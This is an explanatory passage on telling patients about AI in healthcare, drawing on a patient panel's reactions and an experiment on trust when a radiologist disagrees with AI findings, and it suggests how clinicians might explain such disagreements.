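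Patients learn almost nothing from a general notice that "this hospital uses AI". Disclosure is more useful to them when an AI's output affects a decision they have to make, and most useful when their doctor disagrees with that output.

In a project funded by the MPS Foundation, which belongs to a British organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims, a panel of patients reviewed six imagined consultations involving AI. When the clinician disagreed with the AI, panel members felt anxious and confused about whom to believe, and lost some faith in the clinician. One said, "I'm going to lose confidence all round." Some wondered why the clinic had an AI if the clinician wasn't going to follow it. The panel expected the clinician to take the blame if things went badly after accepting the AI's suggestion, and especially after rejecting it.

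A small panel can't show how common these reactions are, but Madanay's experiment found a similar loss of confidence in radiologists who advised less testing than the AI. Doctors might therefore be tempted not to tell patients when they disagree with the AI. That would be hard to justify when the patient has to choose between waiting and having another scan, and patients may find out anyway, since many can read their results online.

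Explaining the disagreement to the patient would probably do more good than saying nothing. If the software measured a nodule at 9 mm and the radiologist measured it at 7 mm, the radiologist could tell the patient both figures, show where the measurements differ, and say how often the software's warnings are false alarms. The radiologist could then describe what each option involves and what would change their advice. Nobody has yet tested whether this restores patients' confidence. In Madanay's experiment, people who generally prefer more medical care were especially likely to disagree with the radiologist who advised waiting, so some patients will still want the scan after a good explanation.
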